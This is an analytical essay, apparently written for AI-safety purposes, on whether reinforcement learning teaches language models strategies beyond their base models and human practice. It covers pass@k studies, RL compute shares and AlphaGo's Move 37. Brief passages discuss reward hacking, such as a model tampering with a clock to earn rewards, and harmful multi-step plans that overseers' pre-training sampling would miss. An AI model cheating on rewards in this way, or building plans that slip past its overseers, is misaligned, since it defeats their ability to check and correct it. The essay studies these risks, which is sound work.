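Researchers can measure how often a starting model already earns the reward. They give it many attempts at each problem, do the same after outcome-based RL, and check whether the trained model solves anything the original couldn't. If it doesn't, RL only makes the model more reliable at things it had already learned from likelihood training, which would support premise 5.

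### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts solves a problem. RL usually raises pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, but pass@1 barely distinguishes a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts from one that never solves it. With 1,000 attempts, the first model has an 86% chance of solving the problem at least once. A large k therefore tests whether a model can solve a problem at all. If RL only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent, the trained model should lead at k = 1 and lose its lead as k grows.

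To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 256 attempts are correct and k is 128. A random group of 128 misses both with a probability of (128/256) × (127/255), or 24.9%, so the estimate is 75.1%. Putting the observed success rate of 2/256 into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 63.4%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

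### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RL. The maths tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a LLaMA model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to AIME24, a hard competition for American high-school students. Other tests covered code generation and questions about images, using starting models that had already had some training after pretraining.

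With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better than their base models in nearly every comparison. But the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a science and maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems after RL, all of them among the 23 that the base model solved. In a sample of coding problems, the RL-trained model solved 20 and the base model solved 23, including all but one of those 20.

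Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it during training, both on its training problems and on similar held-out problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
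| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of problems that the model could solve at all fell slightly. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results. RL makes a model's answers less varied, which is part of the cause, but raising the temperature to restore the original variety didn't close the gap. Drawing 32 rollouts per problem during training instead of 8 helped a little. Adding a small KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to where it started, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

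To check whether the trained model's reasoning was new, Yue and colleagues measured the perplexity of that reasoning under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. For two AIME24 problems, they had each model write 16 answers. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the answers the base model was most likely to write. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was already present in the base model.

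Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a single rare step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea that the base model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000. That idea adds 11.5 nats in total but only 0.0115 nats per token, so the perplexity rises by about 1.2% and the solution would look ordinary on this measure.

Distillation trains a model to predict reasoning written by a stronger one. Unlike the RL-trained models, a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. This makes the RL result more informative, because it shows that pass@k can detect an expansion in what a model can solve and that the base model had room for one. But DeepSeek-R1 got much of its reasoning ability from RL, so the distillation result leaves open how the teacher acquired the new patterns.

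### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can get a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Pass@k might therefore overstate how many problems a base model can solve when k is large.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. The researchers had another language model check the reasoning several times, and they also read many answers themselves. They found that the base version of Qwen2.5-32B often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, and they conclude that RL encourages correct reasoning. Their theory covers only the training problems, so it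 doesn't guarantee that the improvement will carry over to others.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that each model solved. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing also can't explain the coding results, since it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by accident. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the main finding, though it is a bigger concern in studies that draw thousands of answers.

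A model's written reasoning may be correct without having produced its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at different points to see how much its answer depended on the rest. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, and on 19 of them the answer came to depend less on the reasoning. Where the written reasoning had little effect, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. A checker that approves only sound reasoning can therefore misjudge how a model solves a problem.

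### Longer training

Another objection is that most RL runs are too short. Liu and colleagues (2025) claimed that their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), does expand what a model can solve. They started from a model of 1.5 billion weights that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes several techniques that ProRL uses to keep the model trying new things over a long run. One is to periodically replace the model that the KL penalty compares against with a more recent version. The penalty still applies, but it no longer ties the final model to the original one.

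Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, compared two ProRL models with the model they were trained from, sampling between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question. The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model hadn't, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside maths. On three kinds of puzzle, the earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of the starting model even with the largest number of attempts.

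Some of these changes are due to chance. If two models each solve a question once in 4,096 attempts on average, and each gets 4,096 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model solves it and the same chance that only the starting model does. The 48 gains may therefore include questions the starting model could have solved with slightly better luck. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain why losses were more than three times as common as gains.

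Most of the improvement was in reliability. On a hard version of graph colouring (giving each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match), accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both the starting model and ProRL solved every puzzle. On a puzzle about counting the legs of a group of animals, accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% of the questions and ProRL 30%.

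Wu and colleagues found that every other model they tested also lost more solvable questions than it gained, although both changes were small for two models with 14 billion weights. In one training run that they followed step by step, the model could solve extra questions on two benchmarks partway through, but by the end it had lost more than it gained. They also trained the same 7-billion-weight model on the same problems with supervised learning and with RL. After supervised learning, it could solve at least as many questions as before on all six benchmarks, but after RL it could solve fewer on four of them.

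This is compatible with *RL's Razor*, which found that models forgot less with RL than with supervised training. That study measured how well models kept their ordinary accuracy on unrelated tasks, and a model could keep that accuracy while losing solutions that it used to find only once in a thousand attempts.

### When every rollout fails

Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning relies on the base model's existing tendencies but is also limited by them. Random text would almost never earn a reward, so training needs a model that already writes sensible responses. But because the responses are sampled from that model, nearly all of them are ones it was already likely to write, and most of the others are nonsense.

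Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out what this means for GRPO. A group teaches the model nothing if all its rollouts fail or all succeed, because every advantage is then zero. With G rollouts and a success probability of p on each, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

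For groups of eight, this probability is 99% when p is one half, 7.7% when p is 1%, and 0.008% when p is 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, the model would need about 12,500 groups on the same problem, on average, to get one it can learn from. With ordinary RL, the model thus learns most from problems of medium difficulty and almost nothing from those it almost never solves.

But this calculation treats each problem separately, and a model uses the same weights for all of them. What it learns on easier problems can raise its chance of solving a harder one that it has never solved. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts on average. It solves a similar two-step problem 1% of the time, which is often enough for RL to work. If training on two-step problems makes each step 95%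 reliable, the model will solve the five-step problem 77% of the time, even though no five-step rollout ever earned a reward.

### Combining known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL taught a model to combine skills it had learned separately. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, so the model couldn't have seen combinations of them in its training text. The model first learned to predict the output of single functions. RL then taught it to predict the output of new combinations, in which one function acts on the result of another. This also improved its results on longer combinations than those used in RL, and on a different task for which it had learned only the separate skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

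Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). They drew each solution as a tree and recorded its shape. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using tree shapes they hadn't seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult. Pass@k alone would not have shown this, because it measures whether an answer is right but not how the model built it.

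Other studies found that RL can fail to teach models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at separate maths skills through RL but usually failed on problems that needed two of them together, which the training had deliberately left out. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained directly on chains of three to five problems. RL helped a lot if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains, and not at all otherwise, even though the model had each of the separate skills. The researchers say this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

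The zero-advantage problem may explain much of the disagreement. RL can strengthen a combination only if some rollouts get it right, or if training on simpler combinations makes success more likely. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. On chains of four string functions, direct RL stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised practice at combining functions brought models to about 40% on one set of functions and 48% on another. RL then raised these to about 50% and 61%, with at most half as much training as the direct runs.

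*Composition-RL* (2026) also provides evidence, from larger models. It linked pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and tested models on chains of three. Compared with RL on single problems, training on pairs raised average accuracy from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These averages don't show whether the starting models could have solved the chains with many more attempts.

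RL can teach models to combine skills, but this seems to have limits. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After RL, they could combine skills on tasks where they had scored near zero, but they still scored near zero when a problem required a different kind of solution, such as recognising a perfectly periodic path. *OMEGA* likewise found almost no success on problems that required a new strategy. These results give the typicality argument some support, but not enough to establish it, because a model could build an unprecedented and dangerous plan entirely from skills it already has.

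### A few examples from a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to give RL something to learn from on problems that a model never solves. In each round, they first drew 256 answers per problem to find which problems the model solved rarely or not at all. They then trained the model on 20 to 43 problems near the limit of its ability, using solutions from a stronger model, and then ran ordinary RL. They ran three rounds for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

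The new training raised average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while RL without the extra steps lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, there were 538 cases where a starting model failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 other cases where the starting model had succeeded.

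It is unclear how much of this came from RL. Cai and colleagues report results for only the starting models, plain RL and the full method, so they can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the RL that followed. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of one benchmark at the first attempt in their tests, but 34.5% in tests by Yue and colleagues. Part of the gain could come from fixing the format or length of answers. For one of the five models, plain RL did better than the new method on two of the three benchmarks.

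If the result holds up, though, a very small amount of text can make it possible for RL to discover a strategy. Twenty worked examples are easy to find for many tricks. A developer who wants to know what RL might strengthen would have to consider everything in the model's training data about a trick, as well as how often the model uses it unprompted.

### What "already in the base model" means

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. Any finite text therefore has some probability under the base model, including the proof of a theorem that nobody has thought of. If "already in the base model" means having a probability above zero, RL can never find anything new. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so they restrict their claim to what a model finds in a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or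 1,024.

Wu and colleagues count a question as accessible to a model if the model's chance of answering correctly on each attempt is greater than a chosen threshold ε. In practice, the number of samples sets this threshold, because n attempts will rarely reveal a solution with a probability far below 1/n. By Cai and colleagues' bound, 256 failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%. It would take about 300,000 failures to show that it is below 1 in 100,000.

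Training can draw far more samples than a test does. The table compares what a test and a training run of ten million rollouts would find for solutions of different rarity.

| Base probability per attempt | Chance of appearing in 256 samples | Chance of appearing in 8,192 samples | Expected appearances in ten million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 99.97% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 7.9% | 100 |
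| 1 in 10 million | 0.003% | 0.08% | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00003% | 0.0008% | 0.01 |

A solution with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would almost certainly not appear in a pass@256 test, so a researcher would say that the base model couldn't find it. Yet the training run would sample it about 100 times and could reinforce it each time.

The ten million rollouts in this example cover a whole run, which includes only a small number of attempts at any one problem. If a proof that solves a single problem has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each attempt, 80 attempts would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. But tampering with the clock can earn a reward on every task that measures running time, so any rollout on those tasks could find it. RL is therefore more likely to find a general way of cheating than an equally rare solution to one problem.

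### Sharpening or discovery

Suppose a base model produces a solution once in 100,000 attempts, and after RL it produces that solution half the time. Researchers who call this sharpening can point out that the model could already generate the solution and the reward only made it do so more often. This fits the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which only rescales the base model's probabilities. Someone with enough computing power and a reliable checker could also have found the solution by sampling from the base model.

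The case for calling it discovery is that a solution that appears once in 100,000 outputs is of little use to anyone who can't tell it apart from the rest. Picking it out takes about 17 bits of information, which the reward supplies. The sharpening argument also rules out too much if it sets no probability below which a solution counts as new. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games, began with a random network that gave some probability to every legal move. By that standard, training only sharpened what the network already contained, but few people would say that AlphaGo Zero discovered nothing about Go.

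Both descriptions are accurate, but "sharpening" better describes where the solution came from, and "discovery" better describes what the system can now do reliably. For safety, the change in frequency usually matters more than the solution's origin, because a harmful solution does much the same damage whether or not the base model could have produced it. An overseer who tested the base model 1,000 times had a 99% chance of never seeing the solution, but would see it in half of the trained model's rollouts.

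Where a solution came from does matter for whether an overseer can get a warning before training. If RL only strengthens what the base model already does occasionally, the overseer can draw several hundred thousand samples beforehand and look for harmful strategies. This would be expensive, and someone would have to recognise the harmful ones, but it could work. Sampling wouldn't reveal a strategy that RL assembles from separate skills. If a plan has ten steps and the base model takes each one 10% of the time, the whole plan has a probability of one in ten billion, which is too low for any practical amount of sampling to find. Training on shorter tasks could still make each step 95% reliable, and the whole plan would then be about 60% likely.

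The narrowing that Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found can also help overseers, because a model that has lost many of its rare solutions behaves more uniformly, and tests of the finished model then reveal more of what it will do. But they found this narrowing in models with at most 32 billion weights. Companies generally don't release the base models behind their leading systems, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on those systems.

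None of these experiments compares models' solutions with people's. Nearly all the benchmark problems have known answers, so a gain in pass@k usually means that a model has learned to solve problems people could already solve, though its method may differ from theirs. A strategy that is new to a model may be common among engineers, and a base model may occasionally produce a strategy that no person has used.

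## How much of training is now reinforcement learning

The studies in which base models caught up after many attempts used small models, and RL research often uses very small training runs. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists DeepScaleR, which took 3,800 hours on A100 chips and cost about $4,500, and Open-RS3, which took 96 hours on A40 chips. Companies spend far more. Premise 5, that reward training doesn't move a model far from human practice, is more likely to fail in a larger run, because it can sample rarer strategies and reinforce them over more updates.

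### What developers have disclosed

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives the clearest figures. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 147,000 chip-hours on H800s: 101,000 for R1-Zero, a first model trained with RL alone, 5,000 for creating supervised fine-tuning data, and 41,000 for R1 itself. The base model, DeepSeek-V3, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, according to its own report, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). The work on R1 therefore added about 5% to the chip-hours used for the base model.

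OpenAI has given only a ratio, in a chart where its reasoning model o3 has ten times the training compute of its predecessor, o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that the chart must refer to RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has one ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scores about 25% on AIME, which would be very unlikely if that were all its training.

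The next big increase came in July 2025 with Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. The company said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, reproduces a chart from the launch video which suggests that RL compute had reached the level of pretraining compute.

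*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost, but its introduction gives this figure for all post-training and a later section gives it for RL alone. Cursor, which makes a code editor, says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had. Three months later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reported that 85% of compute went into "additional training and RL". If the other 15% is what the company Moonshot used to pretrain the base model, Kimi K2.5, then Cursor used almost six times as much compute as Moonshot did. But the additional training probably includes more text prediction, as it did for Composer 2, so RL's own share is unknown.

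RL still made up a small share of training compute for some models in 2026. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 chip-hours for RL, compared with about 35,000 for continued pretraining and 17,205 for supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Reported amount | Unit | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 147,000 hours, about 5% of the base model's | H800 chip-hours | DeepSeek disclosed both totals |
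| o3, April 2025 | 10 times o1 | Compute, with no absolute figure | OpenAI's chart; Epoch AI inferred that it means RL |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | 140,000 hours, under 1% of pretraining | H100 chip-hours; share in operations | Nvidia disclosed the hours; Epoch AI estimated the share |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Roughly equal to pretraining | Compute, read from a chart | xAI's chart, as Ord reads it |
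| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Over 10% of pretraining | "Cost" | DeepSeek disclosed it |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Post-training larger than pretraining | Compute, with no absolute figure | Cursor disclosed it |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 85% for additional training and RL | Compute, with no absolute figure | Cursor disclosed it |
| Indic reasoning model, October 2026 | 763 hours, 1.4% of the recorded total | H200 chip-hours | Its developers disclosed the hours |

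The models that matter most are missing from this table. There seems to be no public figure for the RL share of GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, or any of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Ord notes that OpenAI removed the absolute numbers from its o1 charts. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending only a small amount on RL. In November 2025 Ord guessed that RL at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not quite match pretraining yet, but was probably not far off.

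RL's share of training may not keep growing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* points out that scaling up post-training takes time because it requires a lot of experimentation and good data. In the mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining gets the largest share of an optimal budget, and RL's share rises and then falls as the total budget grows.

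### Why the units disagree

RL's share of training depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours, money or operations, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process many tokens at once. In RL, the model first has to generate the rollouts one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle.

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) sets out the usual approximation that a model with N weights needs about 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to learn from one. If training uses each generated token once, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations, but it can take much more than a quarter of the time.

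Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for pretraining. For RL, they give 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Suppose a developer divides its chip-hours equally between the two stages. If utilisation is 25% in pretraining and 10% in RL, RL performs 29% of the operations. If utilisation in RL is 3%, that share falls to 11%. RL would still account for half the spending in both cases, because developers rent chips by the hour.

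DeepSeek-R1 is a good test of how much this matters. Epoch AI had estimated that its RL took about 6 × 10²³ operations, or about 20% of pretraining, and cost $1 million. DeepSeek's own table gives a cost of $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, including data creation. Without data creation, that leaves 142,000 hours on H800 chips, which would give only 5 × 10²³ operations even at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 5% to 20% utilisation, the total would be between 0.25 and 1 × 10²³. Since DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the RL share is then roughly 1% to 3% of operations, although it is 5% of chip-hours. Epoch's estimate of the operations was therefore too high by a factor of at least six, even though R1 is the best-documented model in the table.

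Developers also differ in what they count. The hours in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* exclude discarded runs and tests. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends that papers on RL report total operations and how those operations divide among generating rollouts, updating the model and running any model that scores the answers. These figures would at least let outsiders compare one RL run with another.

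### What a model learns from one rollout

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that RL may take up half of the training computation and still supply a tiny fraction of the information a model learns from. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model that already predicts well gets less new information from each token, which Ord estimates at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

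A text of 10,000 tokens therefore provides about 30,000 bits. A rollout of the same length that ends in a pass or a fail provides at most one bit, and only if the model passes half the time. If the model passes 1% of the time, the result provides 0.08 bits on average, because it is almost always the expected failure. An agent working on a task that takes a person an hour or two might generate a million tokens before getting a result, and a text of that length would provide at least three million times as many bits as the result.

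Ord warns against relying too heavily on these numbers. They are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit. The bits also differ in value, since much of pretraining is spent predicting details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while information about success at the task is nearly always useful.

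The low figure also does little to support premise 5, because picking out a one-in-a-million trick takes only about 20 bits, which a single rewarded success supplies. Pretraining needs trillions of bits because it teaches a model about everything people write.

The low figure may limit the breadth of what RL teaches. Ord hypothesises that RL produces great depth in the areas it trains and little elsewhere. He gives the example of DeepMind's game-playing programs, which passed the human level at Go or at an Atari game without slowing down, although the Go program couldn't have played noughts and crosses. If he is right, departures from human practice should be concentrated in areas such as coding and maths, where companies do most of their RL, so overseers would know where to look for them.

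There is some evidence against this. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved on benchmarks whose tools and environments had not appeared in its RL training. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, it also behaved badly on questions well outside those it had trained on.

### Ord's scaling estimate and Epoch's reply

Ord also argues that RL will soon become too expensive to scale up much further. He starts from two charts OpenAI published with o1, which plot the model's AIME score against RL compute and against inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Ord takes the second slope to be half the first, so RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. It would have to grow 10,000-fold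 to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

The o3 chart is roughly consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% over four factors of ten. But the result is sensitive to small differences in how the charts are read. Taken literally, the two o1 scores for RL imply an increase of about 4,300-fold, and the o3 scores imply about 7,400-fold.

Progress from RL has required little extra compute so far because RL started as a small fraction of training. If RL grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining, the total rises from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute, an increase of about 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times pretraining compute, a factor of 5.5. Ord expects perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from RL before the compute required becomes prohibitive.

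Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence behind the 10,000-fold figure is thin. The figure comes from a few points on charts with no absolute numbers, and the slope depends on the training method. In one study, at much smaller scale, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases needed, from four to two. If the same improvement were possible at the largest scale, RL compute would therefore need to grow only 100-fold, the same as inference.

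The reply also disputes that inference will stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached a similar score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold each year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of cheaper models.

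Both sides agree that much of the benefit of RL comes from letting a model make good use of longer reasoning. Epoch AI adds that RL makes possible some tasks that a model couldn't do before with any amount of inference, including many of METR's long software tasks. This seems to conflict with the pass@k studies, in which base models usually caught up given enough attempts. But those studies used different tasks, and a base model would need an impractical number of attempts to complete a task with hundreds of dependent steps. Ord's forecast, if correct, would limit how much further RL can push models, but it is no assurance about how far RL has already pushed them.

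### How far a large share moves a model

RL's share of training compute doesn't show how much it changes a model. DeepSeek's RL used only about 5% as many chip-hours as training the base model, yet it had visible effects. The number of words such as "wait" and "mistake" in R1-Zero's reasoning rose five- to sevenfold during training, and R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Checking one's work is a human habit, but RL also led the models to mix languages within their reasoning. In a test on a smaller model, this mixing grew steadily worse unless the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language.

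A small RL share can also understate RL's influence on a model, because the model may have learned from text written by another model that was trained with RL. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on text from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on text from o3-mini. Epoch AI estimates that Phi-4-reasoning's own RL, which came afterward, used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining.

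Even if RL makes up a large share of training, it may go into making a model more reliable at things it could already do. When DeepSeek built artificial tasks for V3.2, it kept only those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. During RL it also prevented the model from sampling very improbable tokens. Both choices favour strategies that the model already uses fairly often. But those strategies can change during training, and V3.2 went through thousands of steps of RL. DeepSeek also found that a weak KL penalty, or none, could give better results in some subjects, including maths, so in those subjects there may be little to keep the model close to its starting point.

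The length of rollouts also matters. A trillion generated tokens could be 100 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens or one million rollouts of a million tokens. With the shorter rollouts, there are a hundred times as many chances for a rare trick to be rewarded separately. Longer rollouts leave room for plans that no short task would reward, and the individual steps of those plans may look ordinary. A company that doubles its RL budget could be running more short rollouts or more long ones, and the published shares don't show which.

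Marks and colleagues had the impression that their persona account held up as post-training grew. This is mild evidence that a model can go through more RL and stay recognisable. But it concerns character more than strategy, and a model with a familiar personality could still solve a problem in a way that nobody has tried.

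## Strategies found outside human practice

The discoveries made by optimised systems are the most direct evidence of how far optimisation can take a system from human practice. For each discovery, it helps to ask whether people had done it before, whether experts foresaw it, whether the idea came from human data or from the optimisation, and whether anyone could check it.

### Move 37

AlphaGo learned in much the same order as a modern language model. Google DeepMind first showed it thousands of games between human experts, then had it play thousands more against different versions of itself. In the finished program, a policy network gave each legal move a probability, a value network estimated who would win from a given position, and a search used both networks to look ahead.

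The policy network that guided AlphaGo's search was trained only to predict the moves of human experts. Reinforcement learning turned a copy of it into a stronger player, and that player's games against itself were used to train the value network to predict winners. But the search worked better with the imitation-trained network than with the stronger one, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

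The search simulates many continuations of the game. In each simulation it picks the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations from this position so far, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that a person would play, but shrinks as the search tries a move more often. Suppose the network gives an obvious move 50% and a strange one 0.01%, and the two otherwise look equally good. As long as the search has tried only the obvious move, n equals N for that move and 0 for the strange one. The strange move therefore gets its first trial when 1 + N exceeds 0.5/0.0001, after about 5,000 simulations. If it does well, the search keeps returning to it.

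On Move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth row from the edge, where Go tradition strongly advised against playing at that stage. According to Envisioning, the policy network had given the move a probability of about one in 10,000 (a surprisal of 9.2 nats). A pure imitator would therefore almost never have played it.

Experts didn't foresee the move. Manning's *AlphaGo*, a chapter in a programming book, recounts that Michael Redmond, a professional player who was commentating, briefly took the stone off his demonstration board to check that he had put it in the right place. Whether people had played the move before depends on how specifically it is described. It was a shoulder hit, a standard way of pressing on an opponent's stone from diagonally above, but playing one so far from the edge was unusual. Based on the human data, the move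 ranked near the bottom, but the search and the value network brought it to the top. AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that this one move was good, but anyone can now examine the position with a stronger program.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used no human games. It had only the rules to start with, began with random moves, and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

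That score overstates the effect of leaving out human data, because DeepMind had also improved the networks and the search. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method but was first trained on human games. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11. DeepMind also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but after less than a day of training AlphaGo Zero could beat it.

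AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human opening sequences, but later favored variations that people hadn't played. Human beginners learn early about ladders, long zigzag chases in which one player keeps threatening to capture the other's stones, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. Some human practice in Go therefore reflects the game itself, and any strong player will find it, while the rest seems to be habit.

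AlphaGo is a bigger problem for the typicality argument than the program that never saw a human game, because nobody would expect that program to stay within human practice. AlphaGo was first trained to imitate human players and still used that imitation to choose which moves to examine, yet it found Move 37. Starting from human data doesn't keep a system close to human practice if something other than imitation decides which options are best.

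However, Go is unusually well suited to this kind of optimisation. Its rules are exact, so a computer can simulate any line of play perfectly and with little computation. Every finished game has a winner, so even random play produces a useful reward. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, which keeps its chance of winning near one half, where it learns the most from each result.

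Open-ended tasks have none of these advantages. A random network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so a language model needs human text to get its first rewards. Negotiations and businesses also have no exact simulator, and a real trial may take months. These limits are a good reason to expect language models to stay closer to human practice than AlphaGo Zero did, but the reason is weaker in fields where a computer can check the result.

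### Proofs from 2026

Mathematics is one of those fields. In May 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Twenty points in a row, each one unit from the next, have 19 such pairs, and a grid of four rows of five has 31. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that it can grow faster than he thought.

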